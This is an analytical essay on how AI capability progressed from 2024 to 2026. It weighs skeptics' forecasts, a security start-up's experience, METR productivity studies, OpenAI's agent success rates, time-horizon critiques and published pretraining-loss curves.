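Greenblatt expected the doubling time to be about 170 days over the next two years. The figure reported after METR's November 2026 update was about 110 days, so he seems to have underestimated the pace of progress, even allowing for the change of tasks.

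### How the skeptical predictions turned out

A claim that AI has stopped improving usually includes a forecast, which can soon turn out to be wrong. In June 2024 the Obsolete newsletter said that the year or more since GPT-4 had brought only marginal improvements, and predicted that the next generation would disappoint too. The index supports the first statement, since the best model then was less than four points ahead of GPT-4. The first reasoning models came out three months later. By January 2025, in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, the same writer thought the claim had been wrong and that progress might be accelerating.

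Thane Ruthenis made more detailed predictions in *A Bear Case*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On the index, GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-4 and came almost two years later, while GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5 and came five months later.

The prediction failed by that measure, but the launch did not really test it, because Ruthenis was writing about models trained on a far larger scale. He also predicted that OpenAI would instead give the name GPT-5 to a combination of its existing products, and he was largely right. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) presents the model as combining the abilities of 4o, the o-series and its agents.

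Ruthenis also expected later models to bring "meaningless benchmark jumps", so a higher index score could not have proved him wrong. His statements about mathematics are easier to check. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, so the self-described bear had expected faster progress on this benchmark than occurred.

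Ruthenis doubted that longer reasoning would let AI solve all of mathematics, but wrote that if it did, his other predictions might be invalid. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but these results are much closer to the exception Ruthenis allowed for than to the "subtle quality-of-life improvements" he predicted.

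The prediction of his that has held up best is that reinforcement learning would not generalize far beyond work that is easy to check. The weak results on METR's open-ended tasks fit this prediction, but other evidence is mixed. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, March 2026) noted that scores on computer-use tests had roughly doubled in six months, and that the newest models no longer let a simulated customer talk them into breaking a company's rules. But models still gave false answers when they should have abstained, and they had become much more accurate but not much more consistent across attempts.

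Kirgis thought it had been reasonable in the summer of 2025 to believe that progress had stalled, though METR's chart had since refuted the strongest version of that belief. Calling the belief reasonable may be fair for AI's practical influence, which was his main concern, but it is too generous for measured capability, because the highest score on the index had risen by 20 points in the year before that summer.

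### Who expected too little and who expected too much

In an October 2026 article, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts by several groups, as well as his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

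Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advances in mathematics, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

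Some people did expect too much. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers should have expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18. Overall, events moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

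Todd graded his own work and chose which forecasts to discuss. Several of the worst misses were about mathematics and programming, where models improved fastest, so his results don't show that forecasters underestimated AI at everything. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this point.

He attributes his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate, so he often predicted something halfway between. He also read low benchmark scores in percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 4% looked to him like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it was closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, compared with 0.20 for 10% to 12% and 0.81 for 10% to 20%.

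## Gains on real work at a security start-up and at OpenAI

Todd's scorecard covers benchmark scores, revenues and famous mathematical problems. People who build products on language models can test progress more directly, by checking whether a new model makes their product better. In March 2025 Dean Valentine, a founder of the security start-up ZeroPath, wrote in a LessWrong essay that most of the models released since the previous summer had not improved his company's product.

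### A scanner that stopped gaining

ZeroPath is a start-up whose software searches companies' code for security flaws, a job that companies otherwise pay human testers to do. When it began in June 2024, parts of its scanner ran on GPT-4o. Within three months it moved those parts to Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores on its internal benchmark then rose so much that the benchmark began to saturate, and the scanner made fewer basic mistakes and judged the severity of flaws better.

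ZeroPath then tried nearly every major release. An upgraded Sonnet from October 2024, which users call 3.6, brought a minor gain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought a smaller one. No other model made a significant difference to the internal benchmark or helped the company's developers find new bugs. OpenAI's recent reasoning models did worse than Sonnet 3.6 at the scanner's main job. The product kept improving, but through ordinary engineering. Most of the other start-up founders Valentine spoke to told similar stories from other industries.

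Valentine concluded that models had not improved much since August at doing new kinds of work or a larger share of their users' intellectual labor. He qualified this slightly in the discussion below the essay, saying that 3.7 was better than 3.6 but a smaller leap than the earlier ones. He also edited the essay because it had exaggerated his company's difficulties with the newer models. He had not tried GPT-4.5, which cost too much for his product. His evidence therefore covers models that a small company could afford, on one kind of work, over about seven months.

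### Cheating, unhelpful benchmarks and models that sound smart

Public benchmark scores had risen throughout those months, and Valentine suggested three reasons why his scanner had not kept pace. One was that AI companies might be cheating by training models on the benchmark answers. They could do this because almost every benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic reported with their releases had a public test set. Valentine guessed that cheating explained some of the gains but not all.

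A reader replied with results from Kagi, a subscription search engine that tests models on questions it keeps offline. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 69.35% and GPT-4o scored 48.39%, which fits 43 and 30 correct answers on a test of 62 questions. Even without comparing the models question by question, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 38 percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain between these two models, one of which ZeroPath never tried. Sonnet 3.7 answered only six more questions correctly than Sonnet 3.6, and the interval for that difference includes zero, so it is uncertain whether 3.7 was an improvement.

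A Google DeepMind employee distinguished contamination, where test questions and answers leak into the training data, from tuning towards a benchmark, where developers keep whatever changes raise its score. The employee had looked into an allegation of contamination and was confident that the company worked hard to prevent it, although a few test questions may slip through because papers and blog posts sometimes quote them without labeling them. The company did try to raise its scores on notable benchmarks, and the employee thought that it and its rivals were probably overfitting, meaning that scores rose faster than the underlying skill. This testimony covers one company and comes from someone with an interest in its reputation, but admitting to probable overfitting went against that interest.

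The employee also thought that benchmarks had mostly stopped predicting usefulness, which was Valentine's next explanation. Valentine compared them to IQ tests. A person's score on a set of puzzles partly predicts how well that person will do at work, in part because people don't spend their lives practicing the puzzles. But AI companies do train models for benchmarks, which mostly consist of short, self-contained problems. Kagi's questions do not test what a security scanner has to do, which is to find its way through more code than a model can read at once, work out what the program is supposed to prevent, and understand the code well enough to see where that protection fails.

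Valentine said he would now pay most attention to long tasks, such as a public experiment in which Claude plays Pokémon. Readers pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already got much further in the game than earlier versions. By his preferred measure, then, one of the models that had disappointed him was a large improvement.

His third explanation was that companies train models to sound smart in conversation. Security engineers at large companies already have more reported flaws than they can fix, so they want reports only of flaws an attacker could exploit. ZeroPath told the models this, but they kept reporting harmless code as a potential danger. Suppose an old model finds six of ten real flaws and raises 60 false alarms, and a new model finds eight but raises 120. The new model is better at finding flaws, but the engineers must read 128 reports instead of 66, and many would prefer the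 old model.

A reader who worked on the same problem had reduced these false alarms by requiring the model to supply an input that would trigger the flaw. A separate program then checked whether that input made the software reach the suspect line. If a change like this makes a model useful, the original product wasn't using all of the model's ability.

### What a private test can show

That possibility concerns elicitation, the prompts, tools and settings people use to draw out what a model can do. The same reader had also found that the Sonnet models helped and OpenAI's reasoning models didn't. The reader could not tell whether the reasoning models lacked the ability or needed different prompts, and the team had not yet tried to optimize the prompts. Another reader said METR had got the best results from those models with substantially different supporting software.

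When engineers have spent months adapting a product to one model, a new model is at a disadvantage when it first replaces the old one. Suppose a scanner finds 50% of flaws with an old model and its original prompts, and 60% after engineers adapt the scanner to that model. A new model might also find 60% on its first day, but 70% after similar adaptation. The company would be right to report that switching brought no immediate gain, but wrong to infer that the new model was no more capable.

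ZeroPath's internal benchmark may also have hidden some gains. Sonnet 3.5 had nearly saturated it, so a better model would have had little room to score higher. This can't explain everything, because the models still made errors that Valentine would not expect from a professional, and his developers were not finding more bugs.

If a company has never published a test's questions and answers, a high score is unlikely to come from memorizing them. A private test can also measure the job that the company cares about. But outsiders could not see how many tasks ZeroPath's benchmark contained, how much its scores varied, or how large a gain the company would have counted as significant. The essay is good evidence that upgrading models did little for this product in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of work, and it soon became out of date even for security. In August 2026 OpenAI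 restricted its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model's hacking abilities might be critical, according to the company's September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

### Felt speed and measured speed

Valentine relied partly on his own and his colleagues' impressions of the models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a METR experiment with tools from the same months, shows how unreliable such impressions can be. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude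 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that would have taken an hour without AI, they thought they had needed 48 minutes but had needed about 71. Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

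The slowdown was specific to developers who knew their projects extremely well, working on projects with strict standards for new code. The experiment also compared AI with no AI, not one model with another, so it doesn't show whether models were improving. METR (2025) wrote soon afterwards that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers", which it suspected might not be true in general. People's poor estimates of speedup weaken the evidence from early users' glowing testimonials at least as much as the evidence from Valentine's disappointment.

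The 19% figure is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first experiment finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, but neither rules out a useful gain.

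METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the experiment, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might be assigned to do them without AI. One participant described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a programmer has one such job and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the programmer submits only the nine short tasks, the experiment will find no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

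As models become more useful, this kind of experiment therefore becomes more likely to miss the gain. Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on people's unreliable impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, instead of how much faster they worked. The two can differ a lot, because someone might use AI to make a handy chart that they would never have spent a day on otherwise. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports the answers as between 1.4 and 2 times as much value.

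O'Reilly also cites an analysis by the software company CircleCI of 28 million automated runs that build and test code. The number of runs had risen 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main version of the code had fallen 7%. Teams were producing more code without getting more of it into the product. Other changes at those teams could have contributed, so the analysis doesn't isolate the effect of AI. It is still a reason to count finished work instead of lines of code.

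### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give tasks to coding agents, programs that let a model write code, run it and use other software by itself. On November 18, 2026, the company published its latest figures on how often the agents finish these tasks, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Tasks count as successes only if an agent completed them without human intervention.

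The rates also varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Two researchers at the same company could therefore use the same agents and come to opposite views of how good the agents are.

OpenAI's September post describes an earlier version of the method, which OpenAI has since updated. An AI agent classified records of the researchers' work, estimating how long each task would take a person and whether it had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

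Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly distort the success rate. If 100 tasks include 28 clear successes, 32 clear failures and 40 that the classifier can't judge, the reported rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The trend could also be wrong if the share of unclear cases changed over the year. Nobody outside the company can check, because the records are private.

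The condition about human intervention matters because, according to the post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September needed at least one intervention. An agent that a person corrects partway through may still save time, but someone has to monitor it.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the overall success rate on its own. Suppose the success rates had stayed at 25% for serving code and 79% for monitoring all year. If researchers had delegated only serving code in March, and monitoring had made up 39% of the tasks in October with serving code as the rest, overall success would have risen from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. The September post reports a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August. It also reports that researchers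 were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would tend to lower the success rate. The published figures do not show which effect was larger.

Giving different models the same task avoids this problem. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Several models started from the same record-holding program, which took about 86 seconds, and searched for improvements. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, turned out to be noise when METR retested their final programs. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

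Those improvements were still modest. METR estimated that a human expert needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, to make the program 1% faster. The agents were more cost-effective than people for at most the first $3,000 of spending, enough for a speedup of little more than 1%. METR couldn't rule out that the companies had trained their models on this contest. Even so, the agents' progress from no improvements to some supports OpenAI's claim that agents became better at research work, and makes it less likely that a change in delegation explains the whole rise.

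OpenAI's staff value the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months' access to them. The question was hypothetical, and METR's first experiment gives reason to be cautious about such answers. In interviews, researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

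### Benchmark horizons and real ones

Three days after OpenAI's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam used its data to criticize the best-known charts of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by benchmarks, calculated by converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR time horizons. For comparable models, the benchmark figure was 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google.

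Naam also estimated that the best models of September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times the real horizon at OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times the one at Google, about 9 minutes. He attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected. Designers need tasks that a program can grade as right or wrong, so they leave out many of the complications of ordinary work. He also argues that the real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

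OpenAI's published success rates give a rough check on these numbers. The table is based on a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the success rates for the two groups of tasks. Each group is placed at the midpoint of its time range on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
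| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data, so they are only approximate, but the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. His charts look so flat because the 80% horizon grew by only about a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, so their success came to depend less on length. That raised the 50% horizon a lot but left the 80% horizon at very short tasks. Whether progress on real work looks slow therefore depends on the success rate used to measure it.

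Naam's essay addresses three objections of varying strength. One is that the index might be the wrong measure to convert into time horizons. Ho and colleagues' relationship between capability and time horizons implies that the horizon doubles with about every 4.5 index points. To produce a ratio of 33, the index would have to be wrong by about 23 points, which is almost the difference between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores. Scores are not that imprecise, although the relationship was fitted to much weaker models and may not hold at this level. ErnestScribbler estimates that an error in METR's human times could account for a factor of 2.3, which would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 14.

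Another objection is that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data of the same quality. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading less than 1% of its AI research in February and 26% by August. But Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate, and "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's. A lead for Anthropic would mean the whole field had come further, but it would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models did so much worse on real work than their benchmark scores implied.

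The objection about impossible tasks is more damaging. Benchmark designers normally make sure that each task has a solution, but researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver. Suppose an agent has an 80% horizon of two hours on possible tasks, and its odds of success halve with each doubling in length. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, it needs to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80%, so its 80% horizon falls by 75%, to half an hour. Its 50% horizon falls by only 30%, from 8 hours to about 5.6. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80%.

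A large gap remains at the 50% level too. OpenAI's data imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, while recent models can reportedly finish tasks on METR's tests that take people about a work week, roughly 18 times as long. Different ways of measuring task length may explain part of the gap. METR times people who are new to the code, and they can take ten times as long as its own engineers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, a two-hour task there might count as many more hours on METR's scale.

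Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over at work. The ratios of 33 and 41 are much less secure, because they depend on a converted score and on a success level that can be unreachable if a modest share of the tasks are hopeless. They are also not evidence that AI has stopped improving, and Naam does not use them that way. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he expected "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology. He doubted only that this progress would feed on itself and explode, and he admitted that he might join the forecasters who had underestimated AI.

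### When a user can stop checking

Doubling an agent's success rate can make it worth using even if the user still has to check all its work and redo more than half of it. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. Handing it to an agent takes ten minutes of explanation and 30 minutes of checking, and the researcher has to redo every failed task from the start. At a success rate of 23%, delegating saves about one minute per task on average. At 46%, it saves 43 minutes.

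If an unnoticed failure wastes eight hours of later work, skipping the 30-minute check saves time overall only when fewer than one task in 16 fails, a success rate above 93.75%. Even another doubling of the success rate, from 46% to 92%, would fall just short. The threshold is lower where mistakes do less harm or are noticed without a check, and it may be much higher in security or in a long training run.

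Under the same assumptions about time, an agent that succeeds at 25% of tasks, as OpenAI's agents did at serving code, saves five minutes per task. An agent that succeeds at 79%, as they did at monitoring, saves an hour and 42 minutes per task, but the researcher would still be unwise to stop checking its work.

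## The claim that pretraining had stopped improving

Researchers who use an agent see only the finished model, whose ability comes from both pretraining and post-training. In late 2024, several news organizations reported that pretraining, which had driven most earlier progress, was starting to disappoint AI companies. Outsiders could not check this for two years because companies kept the most relevant number secret. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late 2026, and the figures support part of the claim.

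### The reports of November 2024

On November 9, 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It cited OpenAI employees, some of whom thought Orion was better with language but not reliably better at work such as coding. Two days later, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

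Bloomberg then extended the story to three companies. Its unnamed sources said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal hopes, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant. A common explanation was that companies were running out of new, high-quality text written by people. Sam Altman replied on social media that there was no wall.

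It was unclear from these accounts what had slowed. Each extra dollar of pretraining might have been buying less improvement, bigger runs might have stopped producing better predictors of text, or better predictors might have stopped leading to better products. The employees were judging Orion as a product and comparing it with an unusually large earlier jump. Sutskever's remark sounded like a broader claim about bigger runs.

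Falling returns per dollar would not have been surprising. In 2020 OpenAI published research showing that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computation, but that each further cut costs many times more than the last. Suppose every tenfold increase in spending reduces the error by a tenth. As a company raises its spending from $1 million to $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, its models' error will fall from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. Its staff would see each improvement get smaller and more expensive, even though pretraining was working exactly as expected.

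OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The employees had hoped for another large improvement, but the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was roughly on the existing trend for models without extended reasoning.

### How to calculate pretraining loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each point in a text, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. Testers run the model on a real text, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results. This average is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

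If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 80%, 25% and 40%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.92, and the loss is their average, 0.80. A model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. Confident mistakes raise the loss a lot, because a model that gave the right token only a 0.1% chance would score 6.9 on that token.

Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 2.2 in this example. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

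Predicting text well often takes more than grammar. To predict the number after an equals sign, a model has to do the sum, and working out what a program is for helps it predict the next line. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. He also calls such a predictor a compressor. The two are equivalent because a program that assigns the next token a high probability needs to store very little information to record it.

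The loss describes the base model, before post-training, so it cannot reflect gains from post-training. OpenAI's figure for o3, for example, describes the network from which the company built o3, before it used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length.

Anyone with enough computing power can calculate the loss of an open-weight model, but usually only the company can do so for a closed one. Pachocki acknowledges that one reason to keep the result private is that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

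### OpenAI's curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of the training data.

GPT-4, from March 2023, had a loss near 0.91. GPT-4o and o1 had losses of about 0.904, and o3, from April 2025, had 0.902. Only GPT-4.5 was notably lower in those years, at 0.876. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that even GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, differed little from it, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had a loss of 0.761.

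Small differences in loss compound over a long text. Compared with GPT-4o's base model, o3's would give the correct text of a typical 100-token passage about 1.2 times the probability, and Astra's about 1.6 million times.

Commentators read the same chart in opposite ways. Raschka took it as confirmation that pretraining had never plateaued and had just received less attention than reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. The second description better fits the models OpenAI released in the years when people were arguing about a plateau. But GPT-4.5 supports Raschka on one point, because the large training run that disappointed OpenAI's employees still produced a clearly better predictor.

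A flat line also doesn't show that new pretraining runs were failing. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, which is expected if OpenAI built both on the same base model. A company that reuses a base model for several products will show no progress in pretraining, even if a new run could have produced a better model.

Cost may also explain why GPT-5.2, which came out ten months after GPT-4.5, had a higher loss. GPT-4.5 was so expensive to use that Valentine left it out of his tests of ZeroPath's scanner. OpenAI may have preferred to improve a cheaper base model in post-training rather than offer a better one that few customers could afford.

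### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on December 4 with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own loss curve and discussed Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a basis for limits on AI development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 research on computation and prediction error. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 listed the curve's values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

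| Released model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Fall 2026 | 0.237 |

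Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's much lower numbers therefore don't show that its models predict text better than OpenAI's.

机器之心 describes a sharp drop in loss at Anthropic in 2026. The loss of Anthropic's released models did fall faster that year, but the change was much milder than at OpenAI. It fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then by a total of 0.013 between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2. That last drop works out to about 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 dates from September, as 机器之心 reports, or 0.022 a year if it dates from November, when Anthropic announced the model. The curve looks steeper with Anthropic's unreleased models included, because their losses are even lower.

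Anthropic's curve for these models has only one long flat stretch, from June 2024 to February 2025, which includes the month of the press reports. The stretch covers three versions of Sonnet, the company's mid-range model, and may be flat only because Anthropic kept using one base model. The first of the three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already had a lower loss than Claude 3 Opus, the top model of the previous generation. Anthropic's curve therefore gives less support than OpenAI's to the claim that pretraining had stalled across the industry.

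### Large gains at almost the same loss

Anthropic also published scores on AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Readers can use them to compare the quality of OpenAI's base models with what the finished models could do.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
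| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |

The typical probability, which is the geometric mean calculated from the loss, hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, while the AECI score rose 22 points. The three models with nearly equal losses are also far apart on Epoch AI's index, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's version of it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

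GPT-4.5 shows that pretraining still mattered. Although it was not a reasoning model, it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. It scored 12 points lower than o3, which had a worse base model, so ranking GPT-4.5 and o3 by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

The three Claude Sonnet models had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on AECI. Neither upgrade helped ZeroPath's scanner much, although the second brought a large gain on AECI. A loss curve would have shown no improvement from either upgrade, which matches Valentine's experience, but for an unrelated reason.

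Progress also sped up at different times at OpenAI and Anthropic. A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread on LessWrong, breaks down the 2024 bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. The acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both bends may reflect large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. The data are sparse, but OpenAI's bend came during the long period when its loss was nearly flat, so better pretraining can't explain it.

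Open-weight models allow a more direct estimate of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models released at different times and adjusted for the loss of their base models. At a fixed loss, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 10 points a year, models whose base models stayed at the same loss would have gained about 5. Ivanov doesn't know whether this applies to the leading closed models. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining might also put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

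In late 2024, a person could correctly say that OpenAI's base models had barely improved since GPT-4, but would have been badly wrong to conclude from this that its products would stop improving. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, two months before The Information published its report.

### A fall of 16% or 48%

The size of the later improvement is hard to judge from the loss figures alone. The loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a 16% reduction if the best possible loss is zero.

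But no model could reach zero loss on real code. A programmer might name a variable "total" or "sum", and there may be no way to tell which from the earlier code. Comments, arbitrary numbers and the order of unrelated lines are also partly unpredictable. If the minimum possible loss is 0.6, GPT-4 was only 0.31 above it and Astra is 0.161 above it, so the avoidable loss has fallen by 48%.

The minimum loss of 0.6 is an assumption. If the minimum were 0.7, the avoidable loss would have fallen by 71%. The minimum can't be much higher than 0.7, because an unreleased OpenAI model has already reached a loss of 0.732. Errors in a benchmark's answer key cause the same problem when the benchmark is nearly solved.

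The 16% reduction would matter to someone who wanted to store code. With ideal compression, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would take about 164 kilobytes using GPT-4's predictions and 137 using Astra's. The reduction in avoidable loss is more informative about how much predictable structure the models still miss, but nobody knows its exact value.

Neither percentage measures the change in what a model can do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

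### How much faster the loss fell in 2026

METR fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4o to Astra would have taken six and a half years at the earlier pace and 11 months at the later one.

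The exact multiple is uncertain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. The estimate depends on how researchers fit the trend, and the second line is based on only a few models released within less than a year.

In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) objected that METR had neglected a simple explanation for the bend. According to gw, many people in the industry knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a new model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated ideas and growing supply of chips in a few quick steps. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough for a large training run, which outsiders usually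 estimate takes three to four months.

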